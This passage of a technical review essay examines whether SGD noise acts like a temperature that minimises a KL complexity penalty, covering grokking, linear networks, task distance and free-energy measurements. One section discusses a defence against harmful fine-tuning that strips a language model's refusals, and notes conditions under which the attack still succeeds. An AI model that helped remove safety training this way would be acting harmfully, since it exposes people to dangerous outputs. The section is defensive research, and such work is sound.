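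Freezing matters for the KL claim because the final weights reflect a balance that held earlier in training, on a different part of the loss surface. Even if SGD minimised some sum of loss and complexity while runs could still cross between valleys, it would not minimise that sum for the final landscape or temperature. The simulations show that this mechanism can produce a preference for flat valleys, but not that it operates in the MNIST network, because Yang and colleagues chose the landscape's shape to reproduce what they had seen there.

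### Escape times and grokking

Grokking is a sudden improvement on test data long after the training loss has levelled off. Power and colleagues first described it in small transformers (the type of network behind language models) that learned modular arithmetic. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) propose that the network is stuck in a poor minimum until gradient noise carries it over a ridge.

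Ersoy and Wiesner tested this with a three-layer linear network of 170 weights. The data contained two features to learn, with strengths 0.9 and 0.8. They first trained the network with a weight decay of γ = 0.361, which was just strong enough to erase the weaker feature. They then lowered γ to 0.32, where a solution with both features exists, and continued training at a learning rate of 0.08. The network learned the weaker feature abruptly after about 5,500 epochs, or passes through the data, whereas a network with random initial weights learned both features in about 10. When they erased both features first, the network recovered them one at a time, over more than 10,000 epochs.

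To measure how escape depends on temperature, the experiment used five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005, with 50 runs at each rate and a fixed batch size of 64. A run counted as escaped when its test error fell below the midpoint between the plateau and the final level. The logarithm of the average escape time rose in a nearly straight line with B/η (R² = 0.991), as expected if D is proportional to η/B. The slope gave a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05, whereas the barrier calculated from the loss itself was only about 0.003.

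Ersoy and Wiesner attribute this 50-fold gap to an entropic correction from the curvatures in the other 169 directions. But in the Eyring–Kramers formula, these curvatures multiply the escape time by a factor that does not depend on temperature. Ersoy and Wiesner read the barrier from the slope of log escape time against 1/D, which this factor does not change. Their correction also has the wrong sign. They argue that the saddle is flatter than the minimum in most directions, which would make escape faster.

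Most of the gap comes from the value 0.003. If v is the strength of the second feature in the network, its part of the regularised loss is

½(v − 0.8)² + (3γ/2) v^(2/3).

The second term is the weight decay on three layers, each of which contributes a factor of v^(1/3) to the feature. At γ = 0.32, this loss has the following values.

| | Strength v | Regularised loss |
|---|---|---|
| Second feature absent | 0 | 0.320 |
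| Ridge | 0.093 | 0.348 |
| Second feature learned | 0.343 | 0.340 |

The barrier is therefore 0.028, about a fifth of the fitted value. Some of the difference could come from the temperature, which Ersoy and Wiesner estimated from the total variance of the gradients. Any error in the temperature changes the fitted barrier by the same factor. Some could also come from measuring time in epochs. A tenfold lower learning rate makes everything take ten times as many epochs even without a barrier, which adds to the slope.

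A more serious problem is that, at the same values, learning the second feature increases the regularised loss by 0.020, so the trapped state is the better of the two minima. The solution with both features is better only when γ is below 0.295. The barrier to losing the second feature is just 0.009, so under uniform noise a run that had learned it should soon lose it again.

It is also unclear how mini-batch noise could cause the escape. Corlouer and colleagues cite a result by Wang and Jacot that SGD in deep linear networks does not jump to solutions with more features, although uniform noise can cause such jumps. The gradient for each layer is multiplied by the weights of the other layers, so if a feature's weights are zero in every layer, their gradient is zero for every example and no choice of batch can restore the feature. An escape must therefore start from a remnant of the feature.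 At the settings of the trapping experiment, weight decay shrinks a small remnant by a factor of e about every five epochs, so almost nothing should be left after 5,500 epochs, and the long delays in the experiment still need an explanation.

In another experiment, Ersoy and Wiesner trained on only 25 examples, with γ = 0.0025. The result was closer to the usual form of grokking, with a gap between training and test error. The training error stayed on a plateau below the test error for about 1,500 epochs, and then both fell. However, the batch size was again 64, more than the number of examples. Unless the program drew examples with replacement, every batch contained the whole training set and there was no gradient noise.

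Even without these problems, the straight line would not show which escape formula is right. The formulas of Xie and colleagues and of Mori and colleagues, which use noise closer to SGD's, also make the logarithm of the escape time linear in B/η for a given minimum and saddle. Ersoy and Wiesner did not vary the batch size, so they tested only the dependence on the learning rate.

Other experiments suggest that η/B does not act as a simple temperature. In thermal equilibrium, a single temperature relates the size of random fluctuations to the response to a push, in every direction. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, tested six training settings for this relation in small transformers, including the learning rate and the batch size, and none passed. Dong also added uniform Gaussian noise to the weights and could use its strength as a temperature, for example to dissolve parts of the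 network that had already formed. Noise that follows the curvature should fail this test, because the variance of the runs times the curvature then differs between directions. In *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026), a fit to escape times on a recall task needed separate terms for the learning rate and the gradient noise. These terms had opposite signs and almost cancelled when only the learning rate changed.

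### Final distributions in linear networks

Corlouer and colleagues compared SGD with two methods that theorists use in its place, both of which add Gaussian noise to the exact gradient. The first method's noise had SGD's own covariance, recomputed at every step, while the second's had the same variance in every direction. The networks were linear, with layers of 12 × 12 weights, and learned a target matrix with singular values 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4. SGD used a learning rate of 0.005 and one fresh example per step.

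Without label errors, the largest singular value at the end of training was almost exactly 1.0 in every SGD run. It varied visibly between runs that used Gaussian noise with SGD's covariance, and varied more between runs with uniform noise. Corlouer and colleagues suspect that the spread under Gaussian noise comes from the simulation's finite time steps, though they call their evidence weak.

They did not match the strength of the uniform noise to that of SGD's noise. Their setting corresponds to D = 0.0025, which by itself gives the singular value a standard deviation of about 0.05. The comparison shows that uniform noise keeps the runs spread out where SGD's noise disappears, but the size of the difference depends on the chosen D.

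When Corlouer and colleagues added label errors with variance 0.1, the SGD runs no longer collapsed and followed a roughly Gaussian distribution. For two layers, their formula predicts a standard deviation of about 0.022. They show this distribution only for SGD, so it is unclear whether either kind of Gaussian noise would reproduce it.

The strength of the noise also changed a lot during training. In a two-layer network without label errors, the theory predicts that the noise along a feature is strongest when the network has learned half of the feature's strength. In measurements, the noise did peak before the network had fully learned each feature. The networks still learned the features in order of strength, as they do under gradient descent without noise, and SGD mainly changed how long each one took to learn.

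These distributions provide little evidence for or against a preference for flat minima. Rescaling the layers changes the sharpness of a minimum but not the singular values, so the distributions would not show a drift towards flatter weights.

### Which parts of the claim the tests reach

The regression and the two-valley simulations support a preference for flat minima, with noise that follows the curvature. The grokking study supports the claim that escape time grows rapidly as the learning rate falls, but its explanation in terms of a barrier is doubtful. Dong's test is evidence against a single temperature.

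None of the four main studies tests the KL form. In the regression and the two-valley model, the competing minima are equally deep, so any penalty on sharpness favours the flat one, and these experiments cannot measure β, which sets the trade-off between loss and complexity. The grokking study has minima of different depths, but it measured only the time to leave one of them, not the long-run share of runs in each. In the linear networks without label errors, SGD's distribution collapses, so its KL divergence from a smooth prior is infinite.

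A proper test would use minima that differ in both loss and curvature, and count the runs that end in each at several noise levels. In the earlier example, with a sharp minimum at loss 0 and a flat one at loss 0.02, the KL form under uniform noise predicts that the flat minimum's share falls from 79% to 15% as D drops from 0.02 to 0.005. If the shares under SGD's own noise followed a different curve, the formula would fail for any fixed relation between β and η/B. The closest existing check in a small system is the simulation with three weights on a sphere, which matched the predicted loss and entropy but used artificial Gaussian noise. Sadrtdinov and colleagues estimated the loss and the entropy of the weights under SGD's own noise directly in neural networks.

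## Measurements on neural networks

Nobody can count how many training runs end at each minimum in a real network, so researchers have instead measured how long training takes, how far the weights spread and how well the network does on new data. Most of these measurements agree with the KL claim, but few could have contradicted it.

### Training time and task distance

Achille and colleagues tested their account in *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks* by timing how long networks took to bring the loss below a threshold. Their rate formula, which leaves out the barrier, implies a time of

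τ ∝ exp(ΔC/D),

where ΔC is the extra complexity cost of the new task and D is the temperature. In the first test they trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after giving some of the images random labels. A network can fit a random label only by memorising it, so ΔC should grow in proportion to the number of random labels. The training time rose with that number and stayed close to the predicted curve.

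However, Achille and colleagues fitted the constants of the curve, including D, to the same data. An exponential with a free scale and rate can fit many smoothly rising curves. The agreement would be stronger evidence if they had calculated D from the learning rate, batch size and measured gradient noise.

Random labels can also slow down training that has no gradient noise. Near a quadratic minimum, gradient descent shrinks the error along a direction of curvature h exponentially, at rate h. When labels follow a pattern, many examples push the weights the same way, so much of the error lies along a few directions of high curvature. Random labels put more of the error along directions of low curvature. Reducing the error to 1% of its initial value takes 4.6 units of time at h = 1, but 460 units at h = 0.01.

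In the second test, training time varied with batch size in line with the predicted trend. Since D is proportional to 1/B, the formula implies that the logarithm of the time grows in proportion to the batch size. But if time is counted in passes through the data, larger batches can lengthen training simply because each pass has fewer updates. A run that needs a fixed number of updates needs twice as many passes when the batch size doubles.

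Achille and colleagues estimated the distances between image datasets with ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network. CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, was close to CIFAR-10. The distance from CIFAR-100 to a simpler related task was shorter than the distance from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning generally took longer between more distant tasks, and for some pairs it never reached the threshold.

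This result supports using the distance as a practical guide, but it doesn't support the proposed mechanism. A network that has learned to recognise 100 kinds of object already has detectors for edges, textures and shapes, and these would help noiseless gradient descent as much as SGD. Any reasonable measure of shared structure should therefore correlate with fine-tuning time.

Changing the temperature while keeping the tasks fixed would be a sharper test. If two tasks share the same prefactor, the formula gives

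τ₁/τ₂ = exp((ΔC₁ − ΔC₂)/D),

so halving D should square the ratio. A task that takes three times as long as another should then take nine times as long. Shared features alone give no reason to expect this.

### Adding the KL term on purpose

In *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, Achille and colleagues trained a convolutional network for 180 epochs on the ordinary loss, then for five epochs on the loss plus β times the KL term. They chose β themselves.

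Each dataset had a critical β, below which the network fitted the labels and above which it made a trivial prediction. The critical β was much larger for MNIST than for CIFAR-100, and it was smallest for random labels. For random labels, it was nearly the same with 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 examples. This makes sense if memorising each label increases the KL divergence by about the same amount, m nats. With ten classes, memorising a label reduces the total training loss by about 2.3 nats and increases the penalty by βm, so it lowers the objective only if βm is below 2.3, however many examples there are.

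These results show that the KL term measures a real property of a dataset, but not that SGD minimises the term when it is left out of the objective. Here the objective included it, so any effective optimiser would have reduced it. Similarly, a network trained with a penalty on large weights ends up with small weights, but this is not evidence about what happens without the penalty.

Testing whether SGD implicitly minimises training loss plus a KL penalty requires training without an explicit penalty and varying the noise. If the implicit penalty has a coefficient β proportional to temperature, a network should stop fitting random labels at a much lower temperature than real ones. The β corresponding to the temperature at which it stops fitting random labels should also match the critical β from the explicit experiment. Without this numerical agreement, the result would be ambiguous, since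 strong noise could disrupt memorisation for other reasons.

### Blurred images

The clearest evidence that distance alone cannot predict how well fine-tuning works comes from *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019), by Achille, Rovere and Soatto. They trained networks on blurred images, then switched to sharp ones. If the blurred phase lasted too long, the networks' accuracy never fully recovered, much as an early cataract can permanently impair an animal's vision. Training first on upside-down images did no lasting damage.

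The networks did learn from the sharp images but ended with lower accuracy, so Achille and colleagues somewhat overstate the result when they describe it, in their paper on task complexity, as a case where fine-tuning cannot solve a nearby task. In their interpretation, early training leads the network to a solution that is only a local minimum of the complexity cost for sharp images. The static part of the transition probability favours moving to a better solution, but the dynamic part makes the move unlikely.

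The experiment is good evidence that the path matters, but it doesn't show what blocks the path, which could be a ridge, a plateau or a set of very slow directions. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), by Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, found the same effect in linear networks and traced it to the depth of the network and the structure of the data. The learning equations of such networks can produce long delays without gradient noise, so critical periods don't specifically support a theory based on noise.

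### A defence against harmful fine-tuning

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) later applied the transition formula to AI safety. Anyone with a language model's weights can fine-tune it on harmful examples and remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The paper looked for starting weights from which such fine-tuning would be unlikely to succeed.

Rosati and colleagues simplified the formula by removing the temperature and setting the curvature term to zero. This leaves a static factor, exp(L(w₀) − L(w_f)), where L is the loss on harmful data, and a dynamic factor that shrinks when gradients along the path are large. They argue that the defender, who controls only the starting weights w₀, can make both factors smaller by raising the harmful-data loss there.

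Raising L(w₀) by 1 multiplies the static factor by 2.7, which makes the transition more probable. A higher starting point can still delay the attacker, but the delay comes entirely from the dynamic part. In the quadratic example, the run that started further from the minimum had the larger static part but arrived later. A higher loss also doesn't guarantee larger gradients, since a plateau can have a high loss and almost no slope.

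The experiments fit this criticism. Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-chat, an open-weight model from Meta, with 10,000 harmful question-and-answer examples, then scored the model's answers for harmfulness. These were the scores at the highest learning rate in their main comparison:

| Defence | Harmfulness after the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| Raising the harmful-data loss | 0.77 |
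| The same, while preserving harmless behaviour | 0.77 |
| Full method | 0.12 |

The full method also pushes the model's internal activations on harmful text towards random noise in every layer. The defence worked because of this extra term, whose justification is a separate argument about information in the activations. The defence worked only when it changed the early layers. With the first ten or so layers frozen, a weaker attack still raised the score to 0.73. General ability barely changed, as accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 0.46 to 0.45.

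The method's success therefore does not test the transition formula. Rosati and colleagues also report that higher learning rates and more data can defeat the method, and that it fails against harmful questions from a different dataset. Later evaluations reached similarly cautious conclusions, and researchers now use the method mainly as a baseline for newer defences.

### Measuring free energy in image classifiers

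Sadrtdinov and colleagues tested the long-run form of the claim more directly by estimating both the loss and the entropy of the weights. They used a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in which rescaling the trained weights does not change the output, and they rescaled the weight vector to length one after every step. This keeps the weights in a bounded region, so minimising loss minus T times entropy is equivalent to minimising loss plus T times the KL divergence to a uniform prior.

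Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained a small version of the network with 8 channels, which could not fit all the training images, and a large version with 64 channels, which could. They trained each version at 28 fixed learning rates between 0.00001 and 1, with batches of 128 images and 1.6 million steps per run.

Entropy is the difficult part, because an accurate estimate in d dimensions needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with d. They took 1,000 weight vectors from a stretch of a run, linked each to its 50 nearest neighbours, and added up the lengths ℓ of the links. The estimate is

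S ≈ d log(Σℓ) − (d − 1) log 1000,

up to a constant that is the same for every run. If the weights spread out, the links get longer and the estimate rises.

For each learning rate, they then looked for a temperature T at which that rate gave the lowest value of the measured loss minus T times the measured entropy. In the small network, loss and entropy both rose with the learning rate. They found a suitable temperature for every rate they analysed, from 0.00018 to 0.01, and it rose steadily with the rate. ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100 gave similar results.

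Although this procedure chooses T to make the hypothesis true, the hypothesis can still fail. Suppose that three learning rates give entropies of 0, 1 and 2 in some unit. If their losses are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, any T between 0.2 and 0.4 makes the middle rate the minimum. If the losses are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, the middle rate gives a lower objective than the first only when T is above 0.4, and a lower objective than the third only when T is below 0.2, so no temperature works and the hypothesis fails. The hypothesis can hold only if each further unit of entropy raises the loss by at least as much as the one before.

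The measured curves met this condition within a tolerance, after smoothing. Once entropy rises with the learning rate and every rate has a suitable temperature, the temperatures cannot fall as the rate increases, so their rise is not additional evidence for the hypothesis.

The condition is also too easy to meet. Take a quadratic basin with k directions, and let the noise be proportional to the curvature, G = κH. The runs then have variance κ in every direction. Their average loss is ½κ tr H and their entropy is (k/2) log κ plus a constant, so

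T = dE[L]/dS = κ tr H / k.

This temperature exists at every learning rate and rises with the learning rate, so the noise passes the test. But the runs do not follow the distribution that minimises this free energy. With curvatures of 1 and 100, that distribution would have 100 times as much variance along the flat direction as along the sharp one, while the runs have equal variance along both. Their free energy exceeds the minimum by 1.6T. The test does not detect the difference because it compares each run only with runs at other learning rates, not with other possible distributions.

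The absolute temperatures are uncertain as well. The entropy formula multiplies by d, the total number of weights, but gradient noise in small networks has a rank of at most a few per cent of d. If the runs spread along only m directions, the formula overestimates changes in entropy by a factor of d/m and gives a temperature that is too low by the same factor. Each estimate also comes from one stretch of one run, so it measures the spread within a region of weight space and cannot show whether SGD is more likely to end up in one basin than another.

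### Large networks at low learning rates

The large network behaved like the small one at learning rates from 0.001 to about 0.005. At low rates its loss and entropy kept falling instead of settling, so Sadrtdinov and colleagues measured the ratio of the change in loss to the change in entropy during training. This ratio fell steadily towards zero, which they interpret as SGD minimising the training loss alone.

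The cause is that SGD's noise vanishes when a network fits every example, as theory predicts. A loss on an ordinary sphere illustrates this, with each training example having zero loss along one great circle. Two such circles always cross, and both examples have zero loss and zero gradient where they do, so SGD converges there exactly. Three circles generally have no common point, so SGD keeps fluctuating around a compromise.

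If the real network can fit every training example, the gradients of single examples should shrink in proportion to the full gradient. In the experiment they shrank more slowly, as the full gradient to the power 0.78. With fewer training images, the power approached 1. The network trained on all 50,000 images may therefore always keep a little noise, and its temperature may settle at a small positive value. Sadrtdinov and colleagues say that finding out would take an impractical number of steps.

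The low-temperature result limits the KL claim. The entropy falls throughout this phase, so the KL divergence of the runs from the uniform prior rises, and the noise opposing that rise keeps shrinking. This happens in networks large enough to memorise their data, where an automatic penalty on complexity would be most useful.

### The ideal-gas test

In 2025, Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues compared SGD with an ideal gas, letting the length of the weight vector vary and adding weight decay. In their analogy, weight decay γ corresponds to pressure, and half the squared length of the weight vector corresponds to volume. In their network experiments, they trained a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at many combinations of learning rate and weight decay.

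The first prediction concerns the length r at which the lengthening effect of the gradient steps balances the shrinkage from weight decay:

r⁴ = ησ²(d − 1)/(2γ),

where σ² is the average variance of the batch gradient per direction, measured on the unit sphere. Measured lengths followed this formula closely, except at large learning rates and strong weight decay, where the steps are too long for the continuous-time equation.

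The second prediction is a Maxwell relation, which in physics links the way entropy changes with one setting to the way it changes with another. Here it reads

∂S/∂log η − ∂S/∂log γ = (d − 1)/2.

After smoothing, the two sides of the Maxwell relation differed by at most about 3%. This agreement is weaker support for thermodynamics than it appears, because the relation follows from how training scales with the length of the weight vector. If the loss ignores that length, making the vector α times longer makes every gradient α times smaller. If the learning rate is also multiplied by α² and the weight decay divided by α², every step of the new run is exactly α times the corresponding step of the old one, given the same batches. The weights point in the same directions and the whole distribution is α times larger, so its entropy rises by (d − 1) log α, which is the Maxwell relation.

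For example, doubling the learning rate and halving the weight decay multiplies the weight norm by √2 and adds about 15,100 nats of entropy, regardless of the form of the noise. The experiment therefore checks the entropy estimates and the smoothing, but any scale-invariant network would satisfy the relation even if SGD did not minimise a free energy.

The study could test minimisation only in its simulation with uniform noise. In real networks, the potential Φ replaces the training loss, and Φ is defined from SGD's stationary distribution and has no known formula. The measurements also contradict the simplest version of the theory, because σ² changed with the training settings. At the strongest weight decay, the calculated temperature fell as the learning rate rose over part of its range.

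### Language models and adaptive optimisers

Language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradient of each weight by its recent typical size. In the GPT-2 runs of Liu and colleagues, which lasted 10,000 steps, the straight-line relation between the final learning rate and the validation loss was

loss = 3.145 + 110 × final learning rate.

At a final learning rate of 0.0006, the noise therefore accounts for about 0.066 of the loss. In the theory, this excess comes from the weights bouncing between the walls of a valley and should be proportional to temperature.

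The straight line is good evidence for that picture, but an average loss isn't enough to identify the distribution of the weights. Uniform noise and noise that follows the curvature both give a straight line, but only uniform noise leads to the log-determinant penalty that the KL claim relies on.

Adam changes the temperature as well. Under sign descent, the simplified model that Liu and colleagues use for Adam, every weight moves by exactly η at each step. Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of the batch-gradient noise for weight i. Their formulas for the excess loss imply a temperature for each weight:

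| Optimiser | Temperature of weight i |
|---|---|
| SGD | ησᵢ²/2 |
| Sign descent | √(π/8) · ησᵢ ≈ 0.63 ησᵢ |

Doubling the batch size halves the temperature under SGD but lowers it by only 29% under sign descent. If the noise variances of two weights differ by a factor of 100, their temperatures also differ by a factor of 100 under SGD, but only by a factor of 10 under sign descent.

If the noise variance is proportional to the curvature h, the effective penalty under sign descent is proportional to the sum of √h over the directions. This penalty lies between the logarithm, which uniform noise produces, and the sum of curvatures, which SGD produces under label noise. So even if β KL(Q‖P) described SGD correctly, the same term with the same β would not describe the way most language models are trained.

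Liu and colleagues also derived the fastest way to cool a valley. For a single curvature h, the best schedule halves the learning rate at once and then lowers it as 1/(1 + t/t_h), with t_h = 2/(hη) steps for SGD. Simulations with 10,000 weights confirmed this. Cooling to zero would take infinitely many steps, and because flatter directions adjust more slowly, a real schedule leaves some directions hotter than others. It is therefore doubtful that a single β describes the end of training.

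Dong finds that no ordinary training setting acts as a temperature, but the standard is strict. The noise must be equally strong in every direction and must not depend on the weights, so it must not fade at a minimum. Dong concludes that the mix of training data, not thermal noise, controls when a language model forms new internal structures. Dong's finding about temperature is compatible with the straight line found by Liu and colleagues, because their excess loss requires fluctuations but not a Gibbs distribution.

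### Generalisation without gradient noise

Much of the interest in the KL claim comes from the hope that it explains why networks do well on new data. If gradient noise were essential for this, training on the whole dataset at every step should give clearly worse results. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021).

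Switching to full batches alone lowered test accuracy from 95.7% with SGD to about 75%. Longer training and gradient clipping closed most of the gap, which suggests that much of it came from poor optimisation. Adding a penalty on gradient size closed the rest of the gap.

This penalty reproduces an effect of SGD, which limits what the result implies. To a first approximation, SGD with small steps behaves as though the loss included η/4 times the average squared batch gradient. That average is |∇L|² + tr C/B, where C is the covariance of the single-example gradients. The first term comes from the finite step size and is present even without noise, while the second comes from the batches. If C = s²H, as under label noise, the second term adds (ηs²/4B) tr H to the effective loss, the same curvature penalty that label noise produces through random motion.

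Geiping and colleagues therefore showed that random motion is unnecessary, but not that its average effect is useless. The branching experiment of Yang and colleagues supports the same conclusion, because switching early to full batches, without adding a penalty to replace that effect, led to sharper solutions.

A second challenge comes from comparing SGD with Bayesian sampling. In *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained networks many times on the same data and recorded how often each pattern of predictions on a small test set appeared. They compared these frequencies with estimates of the Bayesian posterior, the distribution produced by drawing weights at random from the prior and keeping only those that fit the training data perfectly. The frequencies and estimates agreed closely over many orders of magnitude. The optimiser and its settings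 had a smaller but visible effect.

Mingard and colleagues conclude that the bias towards simple functions comes mostly from the architecture, because random weights already tend to produce such functions. This partly agrees with the KL claim. Among all weight distributions that fit the data perfectly, the posterior has the smallest KL divergence from the prior, equal to minus the logarithm of the prior probability of a perfect fit, so a method that samples from the posterior achieves the lowest complexity in this sense. But gradient noise need not be the reason, since a noiseless method that started from random weights and reached solutions roughly in proportion to their prior probability would do the same.

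The comparison is also between predictions, not weights. Two weight distributions can give the same distribution of predictions even if one of them lies on a lower-dimensional surface and has an infinite KL divergence from the prior. Agreement between predictions is therefore no evidence that SGD keeps the KL term for the weights small.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), Peleg and Hein found a larger role for the optimiser than earlier work had. They compared networks trained by SGD with randomly drawn networks that also fitted a small training set perfectly. Making the networks wider improved test accuracy only for the trained ones, so the benefit of width came from SGD. Making them deeper harmed both kinds about equally. The comparison does not separate the effect of gradient noise from the effects of other features of SGD, such as starting at small weights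 and moving downhill from there.
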